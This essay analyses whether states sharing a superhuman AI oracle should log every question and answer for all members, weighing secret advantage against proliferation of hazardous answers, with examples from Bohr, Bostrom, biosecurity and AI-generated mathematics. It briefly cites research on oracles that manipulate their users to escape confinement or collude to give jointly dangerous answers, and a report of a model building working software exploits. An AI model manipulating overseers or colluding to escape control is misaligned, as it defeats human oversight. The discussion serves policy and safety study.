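# Information hazards of a shared open record of superhuman AI answers

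## What a shared record of AI answers is and what it could give away

A shared record of AI answers is a log of everything that a group of states asks an AI and everything the AI replies, and every state in the group can read all of it. The idea applies to a situation that has not arisen, in which several states jointly control one AI that answers questions better than any human, and each worries about what the others might learn from it in private. The log would prevent private learning, but some true answers help people do harm, and the log would put those answers before every member at once and within reach of anyone who can steal from one of them. The question is whether the members should log everything or hold some answers back. Nobody appears to have argued that exact question in print. Most of the relevant arguments come from nuclear weapons, biology and software security, and they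 need some adjusting to fit.

### The oracle and its owners

Writers on AI safety use the word *oracle* for an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, described a confined system that has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only through text. Such a system still has effects, because people act on what they read. In a toy example from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers respond to forecasts. Once a forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course to make 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6.

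Both of these papers are mainly about an oracle that wants to get out of its box and manipulates people to that end. But an oracle might be misused even if it works as intended, as *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out. Armstrong grants in passing that owners could use an oracle selfishly or destructively, and that its answers might themselves be dangerous. Those dangers are the subject here, so the discussion assumes an oracle that answers truthfully and has no aims of its own. This assumption is generous, but we need it to ask what to do with true answers.

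Armstrong gives a reason for states that distrust each other to share an oracle, though he was thinking of political and religious groups. If any of these groups built an autonomous AI, it would have to give the machine its own values, and the others would object. They would all specify a safe oracle the same way, as one that stays in the box and answers accurately. The argument applies fairly well to states, but the agreement covers only the machine. Two governments can sign the same specification and still want opposite things from the answers.

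A *member* is a state that shares control of the oracle and may read the record, and a *non-member* is any state, group or person that may not read it. Shared control means that no member can run the oracle alone, copy it, or question it without adding an entry to the record. Each entry contains the question, the answer and the name of the member that asked, and every member can read it as soon as the asker can.

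No such body exists, and the nearest things to it are proposals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list an international monopoly on advanced AI research among the ideas for averting an arms race, similar to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans, the 1946 American proposals for international control of atomic energy. They add that such proposals face some of the obstacles that have long hindered the atomic ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) lists a global AI project as one possible condition for relaxing a treaty that restricts AI development. According to the paper, the project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination, and if it succeeded it could become powerful relative to any single signatory, which makes it an odd goal for a state.

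Sharing within a smaller group of countries looks easier. Ben Harack, an Oxford doctoral student, helped write a plan for mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together. In *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project*, an interview with Oxford's politics department (DPIR), he argued that none of these countries can compete alone with the United States and China, and that a joint project would secure their access to the technology. This argument supports joint ownership but does not address what one owner may know about another's questions.

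### Who can read the record

People might call a record "open" if only its members can read it, or if the whole world can. The shared record discussed here is the members-only kind. Non-members can see its answers only through a *leak*, the passing of an answer from those who may read it to those who may not. A public record has nothing to leak, and a criminal gang or a hospital can read an entry as soon as the ministry that asked for it can. A members-only record keeps defences as well as weapons from non-members, who run the same software and catch the same diseases as members. Its secrecy depends on every member's officials, contractors and networks, and if leaks are frequent enough, the record becomes public in practice.

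Suppose there are twenty members, and in one week three of them each ask the oracle a question.

The first member asks what flaws there are in a piece of server software that banks, hospitals and governments use all over the world. The oracle describes several *unpatched vulnerabilities*, which are flaws that the makers have not yet fixed and that an attacker can use until someone does. The second asks how to design a better vaccine against a dangerous pathogen. The oracle gives a good answer, but its explanation of what the vaccine has to withstand also shows how someone could make the pathogen more dangerous. The third asks for a cheaper catalyst for making fertiliser, and the oracle provides one.

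Nobody in these examples needs to have bad intentions. The member with the server question may only want to protect its own banks, but an attacker would need the same text. In the vaccine case, nobody asked for the dangerous part, but a proper explanation had to include it. The fertiliser question is a control, since a rule that kept its answer from the members would be a bad rule, or at least one with a serious drawback.

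### Confidential answers and secret advantage

The obvious alternative is confidentiality, where each member consults the oracle in private and reads only its own answers. Far fewer people then see the list of server flaws, which is a real gain. But if one member has the list, the other nineteen do not know it. That member has a *secret advantage*, which is power gained from an answer that the other members do not know it has. It can repair its own servers and leave everyone else's as they were, or it can break into them, and the others cannot protest or prepare because they do not know about the list. The catalyst would be harder to keep secret, since new factories and cheap fertiliser are hard to hide.

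A secret advantage can do damage even if its holder never uses it. Rendall and colleagues, writing about great powers with rival AIs rather than a shared one, observe that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent has already compromised it in a clandestine cyberattack. Two states might then go to war, each believing that its chances are good. Rendall and colleagues also report doubts about how large a lead AI could give. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others think that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. Twenty states with confidential access to the same oracle would have constant reason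 for that fear, even if none of them had found an advantage.

Members must be able to read each entry in the shared record at the same time, because early access would give some of them a secret advantage over the rest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western AI companies, with three tiers that reflect financial contributions, how much technology each participant receives, and the order in which participants get access. If a shared record used the same ordering, a first-tier member could read about server flaws a month before the others, which would be enough time to exploit them.

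### Information hazards

Confidentiality keeps nineteen members uninformed, and the shared record fixes that, but informing people carries its own risk. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied the usual term, information hazard, for a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". False information is a separate problem. An oracle that got the vaccine wrong would also be dangerous, but rules about who can read its answers would not correct the mistake.

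Convergence Analysis, a research group, published a guide that corrects two misuses of the term "information hazard". An information hazard is a risk, so the label can fit an answer that never harms anybody. The person harmed also need not be the person who learns the fact, and in the cases worth worrying about it is usually someone else. The guide uses a weaker phrase, "potential information hazard", for information that nobody has a specific reason to think dangerous, so that the stronger term isn't applied to whole fields such as biology.

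At most, the weaker phrase seems to apply to the catalyst. But Bostrom uses the term *development hazard* for harm that comes from progress in general, and he points out that even agricultural advances that reduce infant mortality can lead to overpopulation and strain the environment. He adds that this does not make such advances bad on balance. So very few answers carry no hazard at all, and the presence of a hazard cannot be the test for withholding one.

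Bostrom also sorts hazards into six modes, according to the form in which the information is shared. Three of them matter most for a record of answers.

A *data hazard* is a risk that comes from specific data, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. The list of server flaws is a clear example because it gives each flaw and its location, which leaves a competent reader little to work out.

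An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. If the members removed every technical detail from the vaccine answer, they might still publish the idea that one general kind of change would make the pathogen worse.

The third mode, *attention hazard*, is unusual because it can arise from information that is already public. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways of doing harm, so an adversary faces a vast search for the most effective ones, and anyone who points to a few of them shortens that search. Suppose that some of the server flaws on the list had already appeared in obscure technical bulletins, among thousands of others that hardly matter. The answer would add no new facts about those flaws, but it would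 show readers that a better judge than any human expert had picked them out. Justified trust in the oracle makes this hazard worse, since an attacker who got the same list from a committee would have to wonder whether the committee had chosen well.

### What a reader learns without the answer

The danger discussed so far comes from the text of the answers. If that text is hidden, an entry still contains two things a reader can use.

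The question and the name of the member that asked it can both give information away. A member that asks about flaws in server software either depends on that software or is interested in someone who does. If it depends on the software, its question shows nineteen other states where it is weak. Bostrom points out that the better defensive planners focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. Armstrong worried that an oracle itself could deduce huge amounts from any question, and that the people asking could not know how much they had given away. Human analysts infer less than a superintelligence would, but they can compare the question with their own intelligence files. The wording can also give something away, since a precise question shows which line of enquiry its author thinks is promising.

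A shared record can also give away the fact that an answer exists. Bostrom notes that showing something is possible can make it more likely that someone else will try to replicate it and succeed. The catalyst is a harmless example. A rival chemist's chance of success is the chance that a cheaper catalyst exists, multiplied by the chance that the chemist would find it if it does. If, for illustration, the first chance is one in ten and the second is one in two, the search would succeed one time in twenty and would hardly be worth paying for. If the chemist then hears only that the oracle has found such a catalyst, the first chance rises to one, and the overall chance rises from one in twenty to one in two.

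How much this matters depends on what was holding people back. Experienced attackers already assume that any large program has undiscovered flaws, so they learn little from the news that the oracle found some in the server software. The news about the pathogen could matter a good deal if a capable group had not tried to make a worse version because it doubted that one was feasible.

Trying to hide an answer can produce the same effect. Bostrom writes that an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is very valuable and put more effort into it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book by Peter Wright that he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A record that showed a readable question but withheld its answer would attract attention in the same way.

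Entries can also be dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that two oracles, each limited to answers that are safe in isolation, might give a pair of answers that is dangerous together. They had in mind machines colluding to escape, but readers of a record can combine answers without any collusion. An entry that looked harmless when it was added may become dangerous once a later one is added.

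### The two harms

The first harm is *proliferation*, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors. The second is secret advantage. The same text can cause either, depending on who has read it. If only one member reads the server answer, proliferation is as low as it can be while anyone has the answer, but secret advantage is greatest. If all twenty read it, the secret advantage is gone, but twenty states can now attack the same servers, and a thief has twenty places to steal the list from.

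The two harms also fall on different people. Secret advantage mostly threatens the other members, who have a say in how the body works. Proliferation threatens non-members at least as much as members, but non-members have no vote and, if the record is members-only, no copy of the list to help them repair their own servers. A body of twenty states that considered only its members' interests would probably worry too much about secret advantage and too little about proliferation.

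Some of the example questions are harder to decide than others. The catalyst is an easy case because sharing the answer gives nobody a weapon, while keeping it confidential would give the asker a commercial secret. The server flaws are dangerous only until someone fixes them. The vaccine answer is harder because there may be no fix for a worse pathogen, a leak could hurt the members along with everyone else, and the passage a cautious editor would cut may be the one the vaccine's designers need.

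## The case for publishing every answer

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the fullest argument against secrecy between rival states, in his case secrecy about the atomic bomb. His argument is a good starting point for anyone who wants every oracle answer in the shared record, including the list of server flaws. Much of his reasoning also applies to answers, but he relied in part on a fact about bombs that may not hold for them.

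### What Bohr wanted opened

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark to England in the autumn of 1943, and officials there told him about the American and British bomb project. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb, later summarised Bohr's view in lectures that The New York Review of Books printed in shortened form in December 1964. Bohr knew enough about the Soviet Union from friends among its physicists to feel certain that, as things stood, the wartime alliance would not outlast the war. He expected an arms race. He also expected other nations to find the huge factories of 1943 much easier to build in 1953 or 1963, though Oppenheimer thought this had proved only partly true. Bohr proposed an open world, in which people could keep their privacy but anything that might threaten the world's security would, in principle, be open to everyone.

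Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) reprints passages from memoranda he had written for American leaders. In July 1944 he told Franklin Roosevelt that any temporary advantage from the bomb, however great, might matter less than a permanent menace to everyone. To prevent what he called "a competition prepared in secrecy", states would have to exchange information and be open about their industry and military preparations. He doubted that any government would concede so much unless all received a guarantee of common security in return. By March 1945 he was specifying that everybody would need full information about scientific discoveries, and that every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, would have to accept international control.

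So Bohr wanted states to share their knowledge and let others see what they were doing with it. A common record would share the knowledge thoroughly but only partly show how states used it. Members would see each other's questions, but not each other's factories, laboratories or server rooms.

Bohr also warned in 1945 that if the leading country waited to make its offer until its preparations were far advanced, the offer would look like coercion and no great nation would accept it. States setting up an oracle would face a similar problem, since a government that had already questioned the machine in private for a year would struggle to convince the others that it had nothing to hide.

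### Why governments refused

Bohr's first request was fairly modest. Aaserud, who directed the Niels Bohr Archive, writes in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* that Bohr wanted the Western allies to tell the Soviet Union that the bomb existed before they used it, so that some trust would remain for negotiations after the war. Aaserud calls Bohr's meeting with Winston Churchill on 16 May 1944 a disaster. Churchill was preparing for D-Day and seems hardly to have let Bohr explain. Roosevelt met Bohr on 26 August, praised his ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill.

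The two leaders discussed the matter in September and turned Bohr down. They ordered the highest secrecy and wanted enquiries to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill wrote to his science adviser that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was close to committing "mortal crimes". Their suspicion came mainly from Bohr's contact with the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza, who had invited him to Moscow. Bohr had also discussed the bomb with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had no formal clearance.

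Oppenheimer thought that Roosevelt and Churchill had misunderstood Bohr's proposal. They rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb, but Bohr had wanted them to talk to Stalin first and make a public announcement only if the two sides could agree on how to live with the weapon. Later governments understood him better but still refused. The American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy disappointed Bohr because it was not centred on abolishing secrets, and the United Nations never agreed to it. In 1948 he urged George Marshall, the American secretary of state, to offer complete openness on a mutual basis. Bohr argued that the offer would be useful even if the Soviets refused, because refusing would amount to admitting that they lacked confidence in their own cause. Marshall did not make the offer, and in June 1950 Bohr tried to put the same case to everybody in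 an open letter.

Nobody can say whether openness in 1944 would have prevented the arms race. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, said that nothing he knew of Stalin gave any hope that it would have, but he thought following Bohr might have cured Americans of their delusions about how well secrecy works. Supporters of openness often go further and say that secrecy fails anyway, but that claim needs its own evidence about leaks and rediscovery.

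Bohr's idea had a partial trial forty years later. In the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel describes how the Soviet Union opened several military sites to foreign visitors between 1986 and 1989. American scientists, members of Congress and journalists inspected a laser and found that it could not destroy satellites, contrary to what the US Department of Defense had said. They also inspected a radar station that violated the treaty on missile defences, and their visit helped to get it dismantled. Bohr would have predicted roughly these results from openness. But the Soviet hosts showed visitors what they had built without explaining how to build it, whereas a shared record would often include instructions.

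### No secret preparations

The most direct argument for the record is that it stops a member from using the oracle to prepare a surprise. If one government asks for the server flaws to break into another's banks, the target can immediately begin repairs, protest or threaten to retaliate, so the attack loses much of its value.

The second step of the argument, and the closest to Bohr's thinking, is that every member knows it can see what the others have learned from the oracle. If the record contains no new weapon, nobody has obtained one from the oracle, so no government needs to rush to match a weapon that may not exist or to strike before a rival uses it. Hans Kristensen, a specialist on nuclear forces who spoke at the same Copenhagen conference, warned that too much secrecy leads states to make needlessly bad assumptions about each other. He added that some nuclear information is rightly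 secret.

Even a rumour about a hidden answer can start a race. *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own result because they had heard that an AI had proved one of the biggest conjectures in their field. Only credit and careers were at stake there, and governments that suspected each other of holding a weapon with no defence against it would presumably hurry more.

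However, visible questions can cause trouble too. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who fears that people may stop sharing promising ideas because others will now throw enormous AI effort at any problem they hear someone is working on. This matters less in the shared record than in mathematics, because each answer is published with its question, leaving rivals nothing to discover first. But a member could still take its most sensitive questions to a weaker AI of its own, outside the record, so the promise that no one is preparing anything covers only what members ask the oracle.

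A more serious difficulty is that once the server flaws are in the record, all twenty members know how to attack, and all know that the others know. If attacking first brings a large advantage, each government may worry that another will attack before the repairs are finished. Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, argued at the Copenhagen conference that we have to judge openness field by field, looking at which weapons and defences exist and whether they make a crisis more dangerous. Ending secrecy removes the fear of unknown weapons but not of known ones, and we need evidence to tell how far members would hold back because others are watching.

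### Defenders hear at the same time

A complete record also takes away the attacker's head start. For the server flaws, this is a strong argument for publishing, because members can repair the software.

The strength of this case depends on how quickly attackers can use an answer and how quickly banks can repair the flaws it lists. Suppose, for illustration, that a competent attacker needs five days to turn the list into an attack and that banks need thirty days to finish their repairs. Each member is then exposed to nineteen possible attackers for 25 days, or 475 attacker-days. If only the asker had received the answer, only one state could attack, but the others might take 300 days to find and repair the flaws themselves, which makes roughly 300 attacker-days. On these figures, publishing is worse. If the banks could finish in twenty days, the total under publication would fall to 285,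 and publishing would be slightly better.

This count treats every reader as equally likely to attack. That probably overstates the record's danger, because a government that searches for flaws is more likely to want to use them than one that only reads about them. Even so, the count shows that publishing early helps defenders only if they can act quickly on what they read. A member that reads the dangerous passage in the vaccine answer may need years to develop and stockpile a defence, and a hostile reader may need less time to use the passage in an attack.

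The argument also applies to people outside the body, such as hospitals in non-member states. If the reason for publishing is to warn defenders in time, members should at least tell the software's makers, and the open world Bohr proposed would have included everyone.

### Open answers can be checked

Everything so far has assumed that the oracle answers truthfully. A real one would make mistakes, and a member that received a wrong answer in private might act on it without anyone else checking it. If nineteen other governments can read the same answer, their experts might notice the mistake.

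On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. It also supplied some of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

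A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them, and the other two depended on a construction that failed with it. OpenAI revised another fourteen. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that its own audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If the audit found it, the episode is poor evidence for publishing every answer, since OpenAI could have run the same audit before publishing.

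At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the majority without a Lean proof.

Human understanding was further behind. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, an influential statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he was pretty sure of the proof because it came with a Lean certificate, though humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs in the collection so far. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory. He thought seven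 were relevant, and one had been checked in Lean. So outsiders had some machine-checked results they could reasonably trust, a few papers they knew to be wrong, and a great many whose correctness was unclear.

Part of the difficulty was the amount of text. A guide to the collection ran to about 40 pages, and one mathematician found even the list of summaries overwhelming. Some papers were also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. An oracle that answers questions better than any human might produce entries like these every day, and members would probably check very few of them, even if they were free to check them all.

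Outsiders did better with two smaller releases. Scientific American reported that experts who read a paper of nearly 250 pages from OpenAI in August 2026 found that two of its most exciting results used existing ideas without proper credit, although the company had said that the problems had seen no progress for a decade. In September the company published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, as a written paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge team under Anders Hansen then showed that the two did not match. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution. Outsiders could find the mismatch only because OpenAI had released both.

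A log of every question and answer would automatically include the model's failures, which would be an advantage over OpenAI's release. Without the failures, readers cannot tell how often the model is right. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is an unpaid panel of mathematicians that formed after OpenAI approached some of them for advice. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group asked AI companies to publish the prompts they used and the number of problems of similar difficulty their models had failed to solve.

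Still, mathematics is about the easiest subject in which to check an answer. A reader can check a proof at a desk, and nobody gets hurt if it is correct. Somebody checking the oracle's answer about making the pathogen more dangerous might have to create the more dangerous version. With answers of that kind, more readers would mean more people tempted to run the experiment, so the argument for open checking mostly fails.

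### The power to withhold

If the members hold some answers back, somebody has to choose which ones. Suppose they appoint five officials to screen the answers. The officials have to read the server flaws before they can decide to hide them, so their five governments may get the list while the other fifteen do not. A committee meant to prevent proliferation would then have given some members a secret advantage. It could also pass answers that help its friends and block answers that help their rivals. A member that suspected this could not prove it without reading the blocked answers.

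A milder version of this dispute has already taken place in mathematics. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reported that on 25 October 2026 the AGMAI panel advised companies not to choose in advance which mathematicians would receive results first. The panel warned of unequal access, biased selection and companies gaining credibility from the experts they pick. The next day OpenAI announced a proof about Yang-Mills, a theory in physics, and gave it to five chosen physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the physicists had published about a million lines of Lean code but had not shared the model's 1,147-page written proof, and that nobody had explained why.

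The physicists may have behaved impeccably, and their work shows that a small group can check some answers without publishing everything. But outsiders had no way to judge the decision to withhold. At a meeting of mathematicians in London that autumn, Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, asked why companies should decide who may use these tools. He found it deeply objectionable for private bodies to own fundamental knowledge. Ana Caraiani, a Romanian-born mathematician, pointed out that institutions in Romania could not even apply for access to the models, and that most countries were in the same position.

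But Bridson accepts secrecy for a technique that could break the encryption protecting online commerce, according to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026). This is a large concession, because such a technique closely resembles the server flaws. Anyone who accepts this exception has to say who would recognise such a technique and what would stop them from using it. If the oracle refused to give such answers to anyone, the members would not need a committee to read them, but they would still have to agree on the rule for refusing.

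### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

Bohr could recommend sharing scientific knowledge because knowledge alone was not enough to make a bomb. Oppenheimer recalled how fantastic the American enterprise seemed to Bohr in 1943, with its great uranium separation plant at Oak Ridge and its plutonium reactors at Hanford. In his 1945 memorandum, Bohr argued that the special character of this work would make international control much easier, provided that inspectors had the right to supervise it. A government that had learned everything known about fission would still have to build a plant, which inspectors could find.

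Some answers could be misused without anything like a uranium plant. An attacker with the list of server flaws may need only a laptop, and someone misusing the vaccine answer might need only a small laboratory. In these cases a complete record would spread the knowledge, as Bohr wished, without the inspections that were supposed to make spreading it safe. Bohr saw part of the problem in 1950, when he wrote that medical science had also created means of extinguishing life on a terrifying scale, and that these would threaten civilisation unless universal confidence and responsibility were firmly established. Universal confidence and responsibility are a much vaguer safeguard than a right to inspect uranium plants.

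Supporters of the record can reasonably reply that the small size of the equipment is a reason to insist on the record, because the harder a weapon is to detect by other means, the more valuable it is to see who asked about one. If inspectors cannot find the laptop, a member's questions to the oracle may be the only visible sign of what that member is planning.

The reply works well until the answer appears. Members learn who asked about server flaws and when, which confidential access would have hidden. After that, all twenty members have the list of flaws, and any of them can use it unobserved. If somebody breaks into the servers a week later, all twenty will be suspects, and the attacker may instead be a thief who copied the list from one of them.

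The difficulty of inspection is a better reason for showing members every question than for showing them every answer. But the questions alone would not be enough. If the other nineteen governments could read only the vaccine question, they would see a country that wanted to protect its people, and they would not know what else it had learned from the answer.

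## The case for keeping dangerous answers out of the record

People who want to withhold some answers can accept most of what Bohr said about secrecy between rivals. They claim only that a few answers would do more harm if twenty governments had them than the suspicion caused by hiding them. Their best arguments come from Bostrom and from biosecurity specialists. Supporters of openness usually reply that withholding an answer leaves defenders ignorant, and that whoever withholds it still has it. This reply works better against some of the arguments than others.

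### Inventing weapons for the other side

In his 2011 paper, Bostrom pointed out that countries often end up facing weapons they invented, because enemies copy them from stolen blueprints or from seeing them in use. He suggested that the United States might hold back on developing weapons that disable electronics, because Americans depend on electronics more than their adversaries do.

A country with a large lead can lose out by advancing quickly, even if a weapon threatens both sides equally. Bostrom thought that secrets might leak faster as the gap widens, and that perhaps nobody can keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. Suppose the leader invents a new generation every ten years and its rival always trails by one. After twenty years the leader has the second new generation and the rival has the first. If the leader instead invents one every two years, after twenty years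 it has the tenth and the rival has the ninth. The lead is the same, but if the two countries fight, they will use much more destructive weapons. Bostrom advised such a leader to advance as slowly as it can while keeping a lead it finds acceptable.

An oracle might design a new generation of weapons in an afternoon, and a shared record would remove any lead this gave one member, so members would have little reason to ask for weapons. But they would still ask for defences, and the vaccine answer shows how a defensive question can yield a weapon. A second member might then ask how to protect itself against the worse pathogen, and the answer might describe an even worse one. All twenty members would gain access to increasingly dangerous weapons without any of them wanting to.

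Supporters of openness can say that this is a reason not to ask, rather than not to share, and they seem to be right. If one member privately receives a weapon design that leaks a year later, the other members face a year of that member's secret advantage, followed by proliferation. When leaks are fast, confidential answers are the worst arrangement. Bostrom's reasoning fits better with the oracle refusing to answer any member, including the one that asked. Even refusal is risky if a non-member is close to building the same weapon, and Bostrom accepts that a country may need research to keep up with its enemies.

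### One willing person

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a different reason for withholding dangerous answers, which concerns individuals more than governments. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, and none has destroyed civilisation. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one ball that would, unless states became far better at policing their own citizens and cooperating with each other.

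Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear bombs turn out to be easy to make from everyday materials. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and he thinks we were lucky that they do. If bombs were easy to make, cities would survive only if nobody wanted to destroy them. But in any large population a few people would want to, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Punishment cannot deter them, and he finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million.

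If one person in a million is willing to cause a catastrophe and 10,000 people are able to, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about 1%. With a million able people, it is about 63%, and with three million, about 95%. When one attacker is enough, it hardly helps that nearly everyone who reads the answer means no harm.

This reasoning also gives a rough idea of how much having fewer readers helps. Nobody knows in advance how many willing people a new technology would need before it devastated civilisation. Bostrom spreads his uncertainty evenly over several tenfold steps, and estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. If the range is four steps, for example, halving covers about three tenths of one step, or 7.5% of the range. The same arithmetic applies to the number of people who can act on an answer, so cutting that number a hundredfold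 would cover two steps, or half the range. Reducing the body from twenty members to ten would therefore do little, but keeping the answer off the internet could help a great deal.

Some dangerous answers would tempt ordinary governments too. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes it easy to track the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. States rely on these submarines to retaliate after a surprise attack, so each nuclear power would worry that another might strike first without facing retaliation. If all twenty members read such an answer, none of them would have a secret advantage, but they would all be less safe, because even with the full answer they would have no quick defence.

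Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in his Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, was sceptical of the related claim that small groups are becoming more destructive. He had not seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or any of the other usual examples. He also worried that extreme cases lead to bad policy. His first objection doesn't fully answer Bostrom's argument, since one very bad discovery need not follow a trend. His second is a fair warning for the members, who might withhold a large part of biology, and perhaps the fertiliser catalyst too, if they wrote their rules with the easy bomb in mind.

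Bostrom himself calls censorship at best a stopgap, because somebody else will make the same discovery. In his story, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that a nuclear bomb is easy to make and wants his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions. They will ignore him unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. A ban on physics would lead clever students to guess at the reason. An oracle that refused a question without explanation might have a similar effect.

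Withholding dangerous answers can give people more time, but this is useful only if somebody uses the time to develop protection. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first or soon after. But people have trouble building protection against a danger that nobody has described to them, so the case for openness is strongest here.

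### Answers nobody can take back

Members cannot take back an answer once they publish it. Bostrom makes the same point about inventions: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." When members are unsure how dangerous an answer is, withholding it still lets them publish it later.

Suppose they think there is a one in ten chance that the vaccine answer would lead to a disaster costing 1,000 units, and that otherwise publishing would bring 20 units of benefit. Publishing now has an expected value of minus 82. If they wait a year for a study that settles the question, and the delay halves the benefit, the expected value is plus 9. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the danger becomes less likely, and at one chance in a hundred the two options have about the same expected value.

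The example assumes that the members learn something while they wait, but secrecy can hinder learning. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2013 case in which researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. The researchers asked to publish without depositing its genetic sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was known to work. Few research groups could then work on a treatment, which delayed the discovery that the main reason for secrecy was mistaken. When other laboratories eventually obtained the bacteria, they found that the toxin was less novel than first reported and that an existing antitoxin worked against it.

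This is probably the best real example of withholding that left defenders ignorant. Even so, the correction depended only on a few other competent laboratories getting the material, not on telling the whole world, and a body of twenty states could arrange that.

Lewis and colleagues do not recommend openness in every case either. They compare the toxin with a 2001 experiment in which Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations found that their modified mouse virus killed vaccinated mice. Some experts feared that someone might modify smallpox in a similar way. The Australian government thought publication safer, partly because another group might otherwise repeat the accident with a more dangerous virus. Lewis and colleagues judge that misuse of the toxin would at worst produce a new weapon of terror, whereas misuse of the virus finding could threaten civilisation. They conclude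 that publishing the virus finding required much stronger reasons.

By the same test, members could accept more risk in publishing the server flaws than the vaccine answer, because repairs would limit the damage if publishing the flaws proved to be a mistake.

### Skipping the years of expert work

Until now, discovering something dangerous has usually taken a long time. Lewis and colleagues point out that misusing biology also takes money, equipment and practical skills that scientists seldom write down. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. Publishing one piece is less hazardous if many others are missing, and the worst piece to publish is the one that was hardest to find. They also warn about information that can make up for another resource the misuser lacks.

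A superhuman oracle could supply the hardest piece and then explain how to fit in the rest. Someone who needed ten years of training to work out a method might need much less to follow instructions for it. The training also acts as a kind of filter, since it gives teachers and colleagues time to notice something wrong and gives the student time to want something else. (Nobody designed it for that purpose, and some dangerous people do finish their doctorates.)

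Software provides some evidence of how quickly the filter can fail. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at the AI company Anthropic with no formal security training asked the new model, Mythos Preview, to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete working attack by morning. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

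These engineers could use the model itself, but a reader of the record has only its answers. The difference may not matter much for software, because a written answer can contain the whole attack. A reader trying to make a pathogen would still have to do the laboratory work.

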